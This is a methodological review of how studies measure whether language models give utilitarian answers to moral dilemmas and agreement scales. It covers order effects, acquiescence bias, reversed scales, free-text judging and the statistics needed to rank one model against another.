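The order effect roughly halved while the yes-no bias stayed the same to three decimal places, so a researcher tracking only the yes-no bias would have missed the change. The order-effect estimate is imprecise because it comes from only eleven matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons showed similar declines. Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing the two veterinary dilemmas during this period, so some of its refusals depend on the date as well as the reasoning settings.

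The change in reasoning affects what a study's labels mean. In June, "low effort" described a model that reasoned in more than half of its runs, but by August it described one that didn't reason at all. A study that combined the two sets of answers would mix two conditions under one name.

Huang made both measurements through the same command-line program, which adds its own text to each prompt. Keeping the program the same was necessary because a change of program can look like a change in the model. When Gemini 3 Flash was tested both through a program of this kind and directly, its stance on individual dilemmas differed by an average of 0.335 on a scale from −1 to +1. Huang doesn't identify what changed in Sonnet 4.6, and found no notice from Anthropic about it.

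Some models drift less. When Huang sent identical prompts again after two to four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, but its average stance moved by only 0.001. Most of its changed answers therefore look like sampling variation at temperature 1, which averages out, rather than drift.

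## Are agreement scales steadier than dilemmas?

A dilemma with two options records even a slight leaning as a choice of one side, so a small bias can reverse the result. A rating scale can show that the leaning is slight. In Huang's study, acceptability ratings varied much less between versions of a question than yes-or-no answers did. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale also uses ratings, but they measure agreement with general claims, and a model may tend to agree or disagree with claims regardless of their content.

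Researchers give the scale to a model one statement at a time. One statement about impartial beneficence is that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them. One about instrumental harm is that it is right to harm an innocent person if necessary to help several others. Marraffini and colleagues had each model copy the statement, reason about it and then answer. They used GPT-3.5 to convert each reply to a number from 1 to 7, or to 0 if the model declined to judge. They then averaged all the responses, so if the zeros counted, a refusal would look like very strong disagreement.

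### Why a single total misleads

Agreeing with any of the nine statements raises the utilitarian score, so a researcher could average all nine. In *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025) accept that an overall score is possible, but point out that we can infer that utilitarianism guides someone only if they agree with both subscales. Kahane and colleagues found that the two subscales were closely associated in moral philosophers, but not in the general public.

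The table uses the means that Marraffini and colleagues report and adds the average over all nine statements.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | All nine statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 | 3.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 | 3.97 |

Claude 3 Haiku's total almost matches the human total, although it scores higher than people on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 also have nearly the same total, but their scores differ by more than a point on each subscale.

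### What the Greatest Good Benchmark found

Marraffini and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 on two subscales. They excluded five of the 30 scores because the ratings varied too much, which left eleven models on instrumental harm and fourteen on impartial beneficence. On instrumental harm, nine of the eleven scored significantly below the human sample, and none reached the scale's midpoint of 4. On impartial beneficence, ten of the fourteen scored significantly above the human sample. The researchers call this combination an "artificial morality" because it matches neither the public nor any of the moral theories they compared.

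The exceptions included Yi 6B, which accepted instrumental harm more than people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which endorsed impartial beneficence less than people did. The significance tests overstate the certainty of small differences because they treat 240 ratings of four statements as 240 independent observations.

The scores were fairly stable in other respects. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0 moved 24 of the 25 reported means by less than half a point. To check that the results did not depend on the nine original sentences, the researchers had GPT-4 write 110 more in the same style. Three experts on utilitarianism scored them, and 90 remained after corrections. The researchers gave these to nine of the models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than one point between the new and original means.

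One point is a generous margin, because GPT-3.5 and the human sample differ by only 0.28 on instrumental harm. The observed differences were 0.63 or less, except for Falcon 7B's 0.80 on instrumental harm. But GPT-4 based the new statements on the old ones, so a tendency to agree would raise both sets of scores by about the same amount.

### What reversing the scale cancels

Suppose a model would give a statement the rating t if it had no biases. Let a be its tendency to agree, h its pull toward high numbers and f its pull toward the first option on the list, and assume that these simply add up. The usual scale starts with 1 for "strongly disagree" and ends with 7 for "strongly agree", so the model's score is

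t + a + h − f.

The pull toward the first option lowers the score because that option is "strongly disagree". If the researcher reverses the meanings, the list starts with 1 for "strongly agree". She then converts each answer x to 8 − x, so that a high score still means agreement, and gets

t + a − h + f.

The average of the two scores is t + a, so reversing the scale cancels the pulls toward high numbers and first options, but not the tendency to agree. Any effect of the statement's wording also remains, because t is the model's answer to that wording.

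With t = 3, a = 1, h = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the scores are 4.4 and 3.6, which average 4.0. The model looks neutral, but it would have disagreed slightly without its tendency to agree.

Marraffini and colleagues used six versions of the instructions to balance these biases. Two list the answers in words alone, one starting with strong agreement and the other with strong disagreement. The other four number the answers and vary both the order of the list and whether 7 means strong agreement or strong disagreement. The biases cancel fully only if each order and each meaning of 7 appears equally often.

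### Larger models agreed less with both subscales

Marraffini and colleagues report that small models endorse impartial beneficence very strongly, while larger ones are closer to the human sample. They acknowledge that they don't know many of the models' sizes. Four families have two models of known size, and the table shows the means for each pair. It includes the five measurements the researchers set aside, so some of these numbers are less reliable than others.

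| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7 → 40 | 5.84 → 4.27 | 3.89 → 2.91 |
| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 | 5.49 → 4.01 | 2.69 → 2.02 |
| Mistral | 7 → 8x7 | 5.58 → 4.21 | 3.22 → 2.11 |
| Yi | 6 → 34 | 5.37 → 4.63 | 3.72 → 2.80 |

The larger model in every family agreed less with both the instrumental harm and the impartial beneficence statements. In three of the four families, this moved its instrumental harm score further from the human mean of 3.31, so the claim that larger models are more like people holds only for impartial beneficence.

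A tendency to agree that weakens with size would produce this pattern without any change in moral views. The pattern could also arise if larger models were more cautious about harm and less demanding about charity. A weaker tendency to agree would not by itself explain the results for Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, whose sizes are not public. Opus scored lower than Haiku on impartial beneficence (3.13 against 4.43) but higher on instrumental harm (2.97 against 2.12). Reversed statements would help to settle the question, because a model that agrees with everything would agree with those too.

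### What a mean of 4 can hide

Very different ratings can produce a mean of 4, so a model with that mean isn't necessarily neutral. The table shows four invented models that all have this mean on a test with equal numbers of normal and reversed scales.

| Model's behaviour | Ratings after conversion | Standard deviation | Where the ratings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neither agree nor disagree" | All 4s | 0 | Nowhere |
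| Strongly agrees with half the statements and strongly disagrees with the rest | Half 1s, half 7s | 3 | Between statements |
| Always writes "7", whatever it means | Half 1s, half 7s | 3 | Between scale directions |
| Picks one end of the scale at random | Half 1s, half 7s | 3 | Between repeats |

Only the model that always answers "neither" is neutral. The standard deviation distinguishes it from the other three. To tell those three apart, a researcher has to average the answers separately for each statement and each direction of the scale, and check whether repeats of the same prompt agree.

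Falcon 40B's ratings on impartial beneficence show that a near-neutral mean can come from extreme ratings. The mean was 4.27 on a scale of 1 to 7, but the standard deviation was 2.76. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 2.99, which would require every rating to be 1 or 7, so most of the ratings must have been near the ends of the scale.

This was one of the five measurements that Marraffini and colleagues set aside. They chose their threshold by looking at a histogram, and the data have a clear gap between the most variable measurement they kept (standard deviation 1.85) and the least variable one they dropped (2.28). Any threshold in that gap would have removed the same five.

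The bigger problem is that they calculated the spread over all statements, instructions and repeats together. A model that rates each statement consistently, but gives different statements different ratings, could fail this test. A model that always writes "3" would pass, because its converted ratings would be 3s and 5s, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Reversing the statement as well

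In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested whether reversing the statements changes the scores. They used the 90 added statements, after replacing two duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reversed versions, and the researchers checked them all and edited most by hand. For the reversed statements they also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 meant "strongly disagree", a method they call double inversion. A high number still indicates a utilitarian answer, so the scores need no conversion.

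Six models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3) rated every statement twelve times in each form. With the original statements, the results resembled those of the Greatest Good Benchmark. With double inversion, most models' instrumental-harm scores shifted strongly, sometimes across the midpoint. Their impartial-beneficence scores changed less, and in both directions.

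Llama was the exception, as its instrumental-harm score hardly moved while its impartial-beneficence score changed a great deal. Its results are also less complete, with usable answers to 79% of the original requests and 87% of the reversed ones, compared with at least 99% for the other five models. Not every Llama model shows this pattern. *Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test in which Llama 3.3 70B moved from low to high instrumental-harm scores on most statements.

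Five of the six instrumental-harm measurements with double inversion exceeded the variance limit that Marraffini and colleagues set for reporting results. Erisken and colleagues kept them because the excess was not large. Some of the extra spread may come from statements whose scores moved by different amounts, rather than from models giving inconsistent answers on repeats.

### Which change moved the scores?

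Because the statement and the scale changed together, the shift alone doesn't show which change caused it. A complete test would need all four combinations of statement and scale. If the reversed statement is an exact opposite, an unbiased model would rate its agreement at 8 − t. The table gives the resulting scores, where n = h − f is the net pull toward high numbers on a list that starts with 1.

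| Statement | Meaning of 7 | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Strongly agree | t + a + n |
| Original | Strongly disagree | t + a − n |
| Reversed | Strongly agree | t − a − n |
| Reversed | Strongly disagree | t − a + n |

The average of all four scores is t, the value the researcher wants to know. Double inversion uses only the top and bottom rows, which differ by 2a, so a tendency to agree or disagree can explain the shift, but a steady pull toward high numbers can't.

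The original instrumental-harm scores were low, so a tendency to agree would have made the reversed scores even lower. Reversed scores that rise past the midpoint instead suggest that the models disagreed with both forms. A model that answers "disagree" to everything scores 2 on the original scale and 6 after double inversion.

A model could produce the same numbers without contradicting itself. Suppose it rejects the original statement and accepts the reversed one, but overlooks the change of scale and writes 6 for "agree" as usual. It would also answer 2 and then 6. Erisken and colleagues report that the models' one-sentence rationales followed the reversed logic, so the models probably understood the statements, but they could still have used the scale the wrong way round. Testing the reversed statements with the usual scale would distinguish these explanations, because a model that had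 overlooked the change would still answer 6, while one that always disagrees would now answer 2.

If the models did disagree with both forms, a general habit of disagreeing is not enough to explain why, since that habit should also have raised the reversed scores on impartial beneficence. Erisken and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react to the first harm a statement mentions. One original statement begins by endorsing a painful experiment on humans that will lead to a new painkiller, and its reversed version begins by endorsing the continued suffering of millions. A model that rejects whichever harm comes first would reject both versions. Researchers could test this by keeping the reversed claim but mentioning the experiment first.

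Models also may not share the human tendency to agree with survey statements. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that, for questions in English, four of five models answered "no" more often than a neutral format would predict, even when "no" meant agreement. This bias is toward the word "no", which a seven-point scale does not offer, so it doesn't show which way the same models would lean on an agreement scale.

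### Opposites that aren't exact

Disagreeing with both forms of a statement may also be reasonable. One statement in the benchmark says that in a survival scenario it is a moral duty to share food equally with a stranger. The reversed version says it is a moral duty to put one's own food supply first. Someone who thinks sharing is generous but optional should reject both. Their answers would score 2 on the original and 6 after double inversion, a four-point shift that would reflect a coherent moral view rather than a bias.

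The exact opposite of "it is a duty to share" is "it is not a duty to share", which is a much weaker claim than a duty to keep the food. The exact opposite of "it is permissible to do this" is "one must not do this". One pair in *Do No Harm* comes close to this. In the original, it is permissible to manipulate and humiliate someone if that would stop them from harming countless innocents, and in the reversed version, it is necessary to risk the harm instead. A consistent respondent who treats the outcomes as the same in both versions has to accept one and reject the other.

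An older approach leaves out the agreement scale. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi, a model built to judge everyday actions, by turning each statement of the Oxford scale into two opposite scenarios. In one pair, the first scenario has someone sacrifice a leg to save another person's life, and the second has them choose not to. This avoids the problem of a reversed scale, but a model could still reasonably judge both choices acceptable.

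### Newer models

Researchers have used these statements with newer models, but mostly for other purposes. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) used six of the nine original statements, three from each subscale, to give models a moral outlook before testing their political positions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues gave the 90 added statements to models including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with lettered answers from A to G, and calculated how similar the models' answers were.

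Two models that disagree with nearly every statement will give matching answers even if their moral views differ. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models still lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no", including models that reason before answering. Those were logic questions, so the result doesn't show how the same models would use a moral agreement scale. But if some of them tend to agree on such a scale and others tend to disagree, a ranking based only on the original statements would place the first group higher even if all the models had the same moral views.

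## Do free-text answers and stated reasons give the same label as forced choices?

Forced-choice dilemmas and agreement scales both restrict what a model can reply. People who want moral advice usually describe a situation and read what the model writes. A researcher can do something similar by letting the model answer in its own words, or by asking for its reasons, and inferring the label from the text.

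### Political statements with and without options

The best-known criticism of forced choice comes from research on political questionnaires. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models from 2023 the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had given language models this test used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

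When Röttger and colleagues first left that instruction out, the share of unusable replies ranged from about a quarter for the most compliant model to 100% for four of the ten models. In 95% of the 100 unusable replies they read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6% were outright refusals. The instruction to choose had therefore been turning balanced discussions into agreement or disagreement. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only when forced is poor evidence of its values. The wording of the instruction also mattered, since Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to pick an option but mostly stopped complying when the user added "or I will lose my job".

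The researchers then removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral 7B model to give their opinion of each statement in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched the human labels on 199 of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it had options but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. No statement changed in the other direction for either model.

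All the changes went in the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece. The study doesn't show which. Free-text answers weren't especially stable either. Changing the setting, for example from a blog post to a podcast, produced contradictory answers on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 when the multiple-choice question was reworded. The free-text prompts also asked for a "clear stance", so they still pushed the models to take a side.

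Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) does this while keeping the forced-choice format. Its conclusions are about positions on the test rather than political reasoning in general.

### Decisions in the model's own words

Huang tested much newer models on moral dilemmas using free-text answers. The prompt gives the story and both courses of action, and the model states its decision in its own words, without a scale, a yes or no, or lettered options. A separate judge model then classifies the stated decision as the utilitarian course, the rule-following course or no clear commitment. The judge does not have to decide which course is right.

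Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 configurations and had judges from two model families classify them separately. Both judges found a commitment in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, with a kappa of 0.985 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They never assigned opposite courses of action to the same reply. Reordering or relabeling the judge's categories never reversed a decision either.

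For each configuration, Huang also correlated the free-text decisions with the acceptability ratings and with the balanced yes-or-no answers across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases, so the three methods ranked the dilemmas in much the same order.

This is good evidence for using free text when a model has a clear decision to report. Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of writing "no" can't distort a reply that doesn't have to contain the word, and the judges seldom had trouble interpreting the replies. Free text therefore lets a researcher avoid the habit instead of cancelling it out with crossed forms of the question. Other artifacts may remain, such as a position effect, because the prompt still has to describe one course of action before the other.

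As with the ratings, a similar order doesn't guarantee the same overall level, so the labels may still differ. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. One of Huang's judge families comes from the same provider as several of the tested models, and only Huang checked the hard cases by hand.

Huang's prompt gave models two courses of action and asked for a decision, so the 97.5% does not estimate how often they commit when people ask for advice. Someone who writes "My brother wants me to lie for him in court, and I don't know what to do" neither lists options nor asks for a decision. The model might ask what the brother did, suggest a lawyer or set out both sides, and any of these could be good advice. To find out how often it would recommend a course of action, researchers would have to send it messages like this one and count the recommendations.

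### Reasons before and after the choice

A longer reply also contains reasons, which Samway and colleagues used to classify 85 models. They scored these reasons from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). In one version of the scenarios, the model reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save. In the other, it chose first and then explained. The table shows the averages across models.

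| Measure | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons score, all scenarios | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Reasons score, age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Reasons score, fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Reasons score, social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Reasons score, gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Saved the larger group when sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

Samway and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontological principles. Their averages support a weaker claim, that this reasoning is more deontological than explanations given after the choice, since both overall scores are on the consequentialist side of zero. The overall score also depends on the mix of scenarios. The models would have looked clearly consequentialist in both conditions if the test had used only age scenarios, and slightly deontological or neutral if it had used only gender scenarios.

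The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with a single label, because when models reasoned first, they gave more deontological reasons yet saved the larger group more often. Whether reasoning first appears to make models more or less utilitarian therefore depends on whether a researcher scores their choices or their reasons. Across models, the two scores were hardly related (r = −0.17). Twelve versions of one model, each trained on different data about human preferences, had reasons scores from +0.12 to +0.41, but all saved the larger group in 55% to 66% of cases.

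Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses first relies on associations from its training and then constructs a consequentialist justification. That may be right, but the conditions also differed in other ways. The models made different choices in each condition, so some of the explanations defended different decisions. The prompts also used different wording, because models asked for a "Decision" followed by a "Scratchpad" kept writing the scratchpad first, and the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the choice-first version.

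Their results for reasoning models also complicate the claim that models give more deontological answers when they think first. They compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models told to reason step by step. The reasoning models scored 0.16 higher on average, which means more consequentialist, and only DeepSeek R1 scored lower than its counterpart.

### Order consistency and the size of the group

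Samway and colleagues also measured order consistency, the share of pairs in which a model saves the same group when the two options are swapped. When the groups differ in size, answering by position moves the rate of saving the larger group toward 50%, as it did for model X in the counterbalancing example. One model can therefore look more utilitarian than another only because option order affects it less. Across the real models, order consistency correlated with saving the larger group at 0.64, so position effects probably explain some of the apparent differences in utilitarianism.

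### Do more capable models switch theories?

For 30 of the models, Samway and colleagues compared the reasons score with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and understanding. They found no significant correlation overall (r = −0.23). But more capable models gave more deontological reasons in scenarios where the groups were equal in size (r = −0.63) and more consequentialist reasons where the groups were unequal (r = +0.43). Samway and colleagues conclude that advanced models adapt their ethical framework to the situation.

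A model that applies one theory throughout could produce the same pattern. A utilitarian choosing between one person and five will mention the number of lives, which counts as a consequentialist reason. If the choice is between a man and a woman, and nothing else is known about them, the same utilitarian will say that their lives count equally and that the car may as well choose at random. Samway and colleagues class both reasons, "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly", as deontological. The more capable models may just be better at noticing whether the groups differ in size.

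One reply printed in the paper fits this explanation. Asked to choose between two criminals and two women, the model adopted "a utilitarian perspective", found no reason to prefer either group, and said it would choose the first one listed. The judge tagged the reply as "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly", which gave it a score of −1. The reply therefore counted as deontological, although the model had said it was choosing by position.

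### One reply under each scoring method

Suppose a car can save either five people or one, and a model replies: "Save the five. Everyone has an equal right to protection, so the car has a duty to protect as many people as it can." The choice is the utilitarian one, but the reason appeals to rights and duty.

A judge could reasonably tag this reason as "Egalitarianism" alone, or add "Max Number of Lives". Samway and colleagues ask the judge to list the most relevant rationale first. They give the first rationale a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1/2. The table shows the result under each method, with the weights scaled to keep the score between −1 and +1.

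| Scoring method | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Saves the five | Utilitarian |
| Decision taken from free text | Saves the five | Utilitarian |
| "Egalitarianism" only | −1 | Deontological |
| "Egalitarianism", then "Max Number of Lives" | (½ − 1) / 1½ = −0.33 | Leans deontological |
| "Max Number of Lives", then "Egalitarianism" | (1 − ½) / 1½ = +0.33 | Leans consequentialist |
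| Does the explanation support the answer? | Yes | None |

The example is plausible, because models that cited egalitarian reasons more often before choosing also tended to save the larger group more often. The reply is also coherent, since a deontologist may believe in a duty to rescue as many people as possible when every option leaves someone to die. A utilitarian could accept most of it too, because utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally. The labels for the decision and the justification conflict only if a study treats each of them as the model's moral theory.

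### Explanations that contradict the answer

In that example the explanation at least supports the choice. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for replies where it does not. They gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, and required them to answer "Yes" or "No" to pulling the lever and then explain their answer. In nine of the ten conditions, they also told the model to follow a particular outlook, such as utilitarianism, deontology or loyalty to family.

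With no outlook specified, Ding and colleagues judged that the explanation contradicted the answer in 8% of replies (about 30 of 378). The rate was 5% under utilitarianism and 14% under deontology, the highest of the ten rates. They report that explanations in the deontology condition often included a rule against harming innocent people, even though the answer was based on consequences.

Such a reply isn't always contradictory, because a model may mention the rule and then argue that five deaths are bad enough to override it. Ding and colleagues flagged contradictions by hand, so the rates depend on which replies they counted as contradictory.

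They also treat the share of "yes" answers as a measure of utilitarian strength, which works for only some of the problems. In one, pulling the lever kills a stranger instead of the decision-maker's best friend, so a "yes" saves no additional lives. This may be one reason telling models to follow deontology lowered the share of "yes" answers only from 66% to 63%. Another possible reason is that many deontologists would pull the lever in the standard case.

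### Errors in classifying reasons

Finding a decision in a reply is easier than classifying the reasons for it. To check their judge, Samway and colleagues had one graduate student tag 64 replies and another tag eight. About 85% of the judge's tags matched a human tag, and the judge found about 86% of the tags the humans had assigned. The two students agreed well with each other (kappa 0.81), but that figure is based on only eight replies. All the checked replies came from two models in the reasons-first condition, so we don't know whether the judge was equally accurate on explanations written after the choice. A difference in accuracy could explain some of the gap between +0.05 and +0.23.

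The scores hardly depended on which model acted as judge. Samway and colleagues had three judge models score replies from nine models, and the correlations between the judges' scores were all at least 0.987. Rewording the dilemmas also left the models in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.93. These figures suggest that the ranking is reliable for very different models. But the researchers chose the nine for their diverse scores, which makes high correlations more likely. Agreement between the judges is also not evidence that the list of rationales is right, because all three used the same list. If "Egalitarianism" belongs on the consequentialist side, or on neither, all three sets of scores contain the same error.

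Another problem is that the judge is told to identify which rationales are "present" in the reasoning, not which one settled the choice. In one of the printed replies, a model had to save either an elderly woman or an elderly man. It considered future contributions and dependents, but had too little information about either, and chose the woman because society may tend to put women first. The judge tagged the reply "Max Future Contribution" and "Max Dependents", so it counts as fully consequentialist even though neither consideration settled the choice.

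In another printed reply, about a choice between saving five men and five homeless people, the model wrote that it might be slightly better to save the group with the higher social standing, but then chose the homeless people. The judge tagged the reasoning as "Pick Randomly" and "Save the Underprivileged", so the reply counted as fully deontological even though its explanation contradicted its choice.

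### Do the stated reasons explain the choice?

Even a perfect judge can only classify what the model wrote. If a model writes its choice before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Ding and colleagues' format also put the answer first, so an explanation that fits the answer may be only a good defence of it.

Reasons written before the choice can influence it, but they don't have to. Samway and colleagues found that how often a model cited particular rationales correlated more strongly with how often it saved the larger group if the reasons came before the choice rather than after. They take this as a sign that reasoning before the choice reflects the decision process better than later explanations do, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. The correlation is also across whole models, not individual replies, and a model may often mention the number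 of lives and often save the larger group without the first causing the second.

Swapping the options is a more direct test. Suppose a model saves a boy rather than an elderly man when the boy is listed first, and says it did so because the boy has more years to live. When the man is listed first, it saves him and says it did so because he is more vulnerable. Each explanation fits its choice, and a judge would correctly tag the first as consequentialist and the second as deontological. The average score is 0, which looks like a balance between the two theories, although the order of the options decided both cases.

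Researchers could also edit the reasoning before the model chooses. If a model has written that option A saves five people and option B saves one, researchers can swap the two numbers in both the scenario and the reasoning, then let the model continue. A model that relies on the number of lives should now choose B. If it still chooses A, it did not base its choice on the number it cited.

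## What must a study show before it calls one model more utilitarian than another?

A choice may depend on the number of lives at stake and still not be utilitarian. A study that ranks models by their utilitarian answers must therefore explain what those answers express. It must also show that the gap between the models is larger than the shifts caused by order, wording and the choice of dilemmas.

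### What accepting a sacrifice expresses

Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that sacrificial dilemmas reveal little about utilitarianism. Accepting a sacrifice does not commit a person to maximizing total welfare or to counting everyone's welfare equally. Ordinary morality also gives weight to numbers and allows many rules to be broken to prevent a great enough harm. Someone who would push one man to save five may accept the rule against killing but think that preventing five deaths is enough to override it.

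Researchers could give a model the cases Kahane suggests, which would distinguish this person from a utilitarian. The table also includes a question about money to test impartiality, the part of utilitarianism that trolley cases leave out.

| Question | Utilitarian | Someone with an overridable rule against killing |
|---|---|---|
| May one kill one person to save five? | Yes | Perhaps |
| May one kill one person to save two? | Yes | Probably not |
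| May one kill fifty people to save fifty-one? | Yes | Probably not |
| Is it wrong to refuse to kill one to save five? | Yes | No |
| Must one help distant strangers before one's family if that does more good? | Yes | No |

A study limited to the first question can't distinguish the two. Some dilemmas separate the theories even less. One widely used set included a case about murdering an annoying architect, and researchers scored approval of the murder as utilitarian. In other cases the sacrifice also saves the decision-maker, so an egoist would accept it too.

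Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested the argument on people. In their first study, 194 Americans answered four dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and several questionnaires. Accepting the sacrifices correlated with psychopathy (r = 0.29) and with tolerance of business misconduct, such as padding an expense account (r = 0.25). These correlations are modest, and a sincere utilitarian might also reject some conventional business norms. The researchers therefore also measured impartial concern more directly, for example by asking how much of an unexpected bonus people would give to a charity for the developing world. Accepting the sacrifices was not associated with such concern, even after they controlled for antisocial tendencies.

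*Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion for both philosophers and ordinary people. It used process dissociation, which presents each dilemma in two versions with different outcomes. This gives separate estimates of a person's sensitivity to outcomes and their tendency to reject harm whatever the outcome. The difference in method could explain part of the disagreement, because callous people and people who care a great deal about outcomes may both accept the standard sacrifice.

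The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* reports that philosophers who identify as consequentialists accept sacrificial harm more often than other philosophers. It calls it a non sequitur to infer that laypeople who also accept it are consequentialists, since they may have other reasons.

Researchers can keep the label without settling this dispute if they use it only to describe answers. *Is it fair to kill one to save five?* (Conway et al., 2024) treats even its two separate estimates as patterns of responding rather than philosophical commitments. On this reading, "G is more utilitarian than H" means that model G gives more utilitarian answers than model H to a stated kind of dilemma. It implies nothing about how either model would answer questions about charity or family. This much narrower claim still fails if the difference comes from the order of the options.

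### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate with properties it is supposed to be distinct from.

Huang found agreement between ratings, balanced yes-or-no answers and free-text decisions, which is an example of convergent validity. Huang also calculated generalizability, which is how well a single randomly chosen version of the rating question preserves the order of the dilemmas. It was between 0.79 and 0.97 in every configuration, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

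These results compare dilemmas within one model. To rank models, researchers also need the methods to agree on which model scores higher. Two models could swap ranks between formats even if each model's ordering of the dilemmas stayed the same.

If the dilemmas are supposed to measure concern for the greater good, the correlation with business misconduct shows poor discriminant validity, because such concern gives people no reason to tolerate a padded expense account. With language models, an obvious possibility to rule out is a response habit, such as a tendency to say "yes". A researcher could ask each model yes-or-no questions with arbitrary answers, such as whether a hidden coin landed heads. If the models that say "yes" most often to these questions also have the highest utilitarian scores, the scores may reflect the habit.

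### Where a difference between models comes from

Suppose several models answer the same dilemmas in the same wordings, several times each. We can write each recorded answer as a sum:

answer = overall average + model + dilemma + wording + model × dilemma + model × wording + dilemma × wording + model × dilemma × wording + repeat.

The products are interactions. "Model × wording", for example, is the extent to which a wording raises one model's score more than another's. The terms without "model" cancel when we subtract one model's average from another's, apart from the random variation between repeats. A harsh wording that lowers every score by 20 points therefore doesn't affect the comparison. With D dilemmas, W wordings and R replies to each prompt, the variance of the difference between two models is

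2 × (σ_MD²/D + σ_MW²/W + σ_MDW²/(DW) + σ_R²/(DWR)),

where the subscripts stand for model (M), dilemma (D), wording (W) and repeat (R).

Suppose σ_MD is 15 percentage points, σ_MW and σ_MDW are both 10, and σ_R² is 0.15. A study with 20 dilemmas, one wording and 50 replies to each prompt has a standard error of

√(2 × (0.0225/20 + 0.01/1 + 0.01/20 + 0.15/1,000)) = 0.15, or 15 points.

If one model is really 10 points more utilitarian than the other, this study has about a 26% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. The interaction between model and wording accounts for 85% of the error variance, and adding dilemmas or replies would not reduce that part.

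The table shows what such an interaction looks like for two invented models and four paraphrases of the same questions.

| Wording | Model G | Model H | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | +30 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | −15 |
| Average | 65% | 55% | +10 |

G leads by 10 points on average, but a study that used only the fourth wording would have put H ahead by 15. The four differences vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 10 points, so a new set of paraphrases could easily erase or reverse the lead. A researcher can report that G gave more utilitarian answers on average across these four wordings, but the table doesn't support the general claim that G is more utilitarian.

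In Himmelreich's footbridge results, the ranking of two models reverses when one wording is removed. Across all four wordings, GPT-4o-mini averages 25% utilitarian answers and o3 averages 16%. But one wording is about permissibility, which is a different moral question from the other three. Without it, GPT-4o-mini averages 2% and o3 averages 18%.

### What resampling the dilemmas adds

An average difference can also depend on a few dilemmas, which a researcher can check with a bootstrap. From a set of 20 dilemmas, a program draws 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It calculates the difference between the models on this new set and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval.

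Suppose G scores 5 points higher than H on ten of twenty dilemmas and 15 points higher on the other ten. The average difference is 10 points, and the interval runs from about 8 to 12. Now suppose the models score the same on eighteen dilemmas and G scores 100 points higher on the other two. The average is again 10, but about 12% of the resampled sets contain neither of those two dilemmas, and the interval runs from 0 to 25. More replies to the same dilemmas would not change either interval. In the second case, the researcher has found two dilemmas on which the models differ, but has weak evidence of a general difference.

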